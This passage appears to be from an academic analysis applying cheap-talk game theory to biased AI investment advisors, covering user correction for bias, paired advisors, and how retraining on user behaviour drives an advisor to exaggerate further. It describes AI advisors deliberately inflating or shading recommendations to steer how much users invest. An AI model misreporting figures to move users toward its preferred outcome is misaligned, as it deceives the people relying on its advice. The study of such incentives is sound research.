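The user does not need to know the bias exactly. Someone who assumes it is $10,000 when it is really $4,000 will invest $6,000 too little, which is about half the typical error in equilibrium. A user who can compare past recommendations with the sums that turned out to be right could also estimate the bias.

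However, literal users all err in the same direction, whereas errors in equilibrium cancel out. If 1,000 users follow an advisor that adds $4,000 to each recommendation, they invest $4 million too much in total. An individual user may prefer this inflated advice to vague advice, but a regulator concerned about overselling may not.

The models' habit of stating the sum they want would also change the value of a second opinion. No experiment described here tested language models in pairs, so the following assumes that each advisor would keep doing this.

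- Two upward-biased advisors, with biases of $5,000 and $10,000, recommend $45,000 and $50,000 when the right sum is $40,000. Taking the lower report leaves the user $5,000 too high, whereas in the truthful equilibrium that rule reveals the sum exactly.
- Two opposed advisors with biases of $5,000 recommend $45,000 and $35,000, and the average is exactly right. A user who followed the equilibrium rule for deterring lies would invest at most $35,000 or at least $45,000, and so would be wrong by $5,000 or more.
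- If one advisor is biased only about the bakery and the other only about the bicycle shop, asking each about the other's business still works, because each has no reason to shade that figure.

Averaging is the better rule for opposed advisors who speak like this, but it works poorly once they know about it, because either could then move the investment by exaggerating more.

### When users' responses feed back into training

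The reassuring results for θ + b depend on the advisor not reacting to the user's correction. Suppose an advisor has a bias of $5,000, and its developer retrains it on how much users actually invest. Each time users learn to correct for its exaggeration, the advisor exaggerates more. Minozzi and Woon (2018) describe this spiral and note that if there is a highest possible message, all reports eventually reach it and the result is babbling.

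The damage would come slowly. If the advisor adds another $5,000 in each round and cannot recommend more than $100,000, then after five rounds it recommends $100,000 whenever the right sum is above $75,000. Users who know how much the advisor currently adds can still work out any lower sum exactly, and the typical error is about $3,600. The typical error does not exceed the $12,600 of the most informative equilibrium until the twelfth round, and the recommendations are not all the same until after the twentieth. Users who had not noticed the latest retraining would invest $5,000 too much.

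A learning algorithm need not follow this spiral to the end. Calvano and colleagues studied an algorithm that faces a principal who always knows the algorithm's current rule. They prove that a biased advisor's behaviour never settles down. The partition equilibria are unstable, so an advisor that started in one would drift away.

In their simulations, the advisor typically sends one message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold it reveals almost everything, but the meaning of its messages keeps changing. In each state it has an incentive to send the message that currently stands for the next state up, and when it does, the principal reinterprets that message. Both players always did better in these simulations than in the best equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan, who also simulated learners on both sides, likewise found that the advisor conveys a lot of information, but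 tends to convey less as the bias grows.

Feedback therefore restores the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't necessarily produce the vagueness that Crawford and Sobel predicted. The good outcome for users depends on their correcting for the algorithm's current habits. Calvano and colleagues assume that users do this, supposing that people learn those habits faster than the algorithm changes them. Someone who asks for advice twice a year would probably apply an outdated correction.

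Learning can also cause distortion when there is no conflict of interest. Calvano and colleagues prove that an unbiased advisor learns to communicate even if its first messages are meaningless. In their main setting, any rule it settles on achieves at least 98 percent of the gain from full revelation. The shortfall comes from the random messages the advisor sends in order to learn. Suppose it sends a random figure one time in ten and otherwise tells the truth. A user who hears $90,000 should then invest only $86,000, since the figure might be random. An advisor that wants the user to invest $90,000 does better to say $95,000, because the user then invests $90,500.

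At high enough rates of experimentation, full revelation is no longer stable, and reports bunch at the ends of the scale. An unbiased advisor of this kind overstates high sums and understates low ones. A developer who noticed only the overstated high sums might conclude that the advisor was biased towards larger investments, so it would help to check its reports of low sums too.
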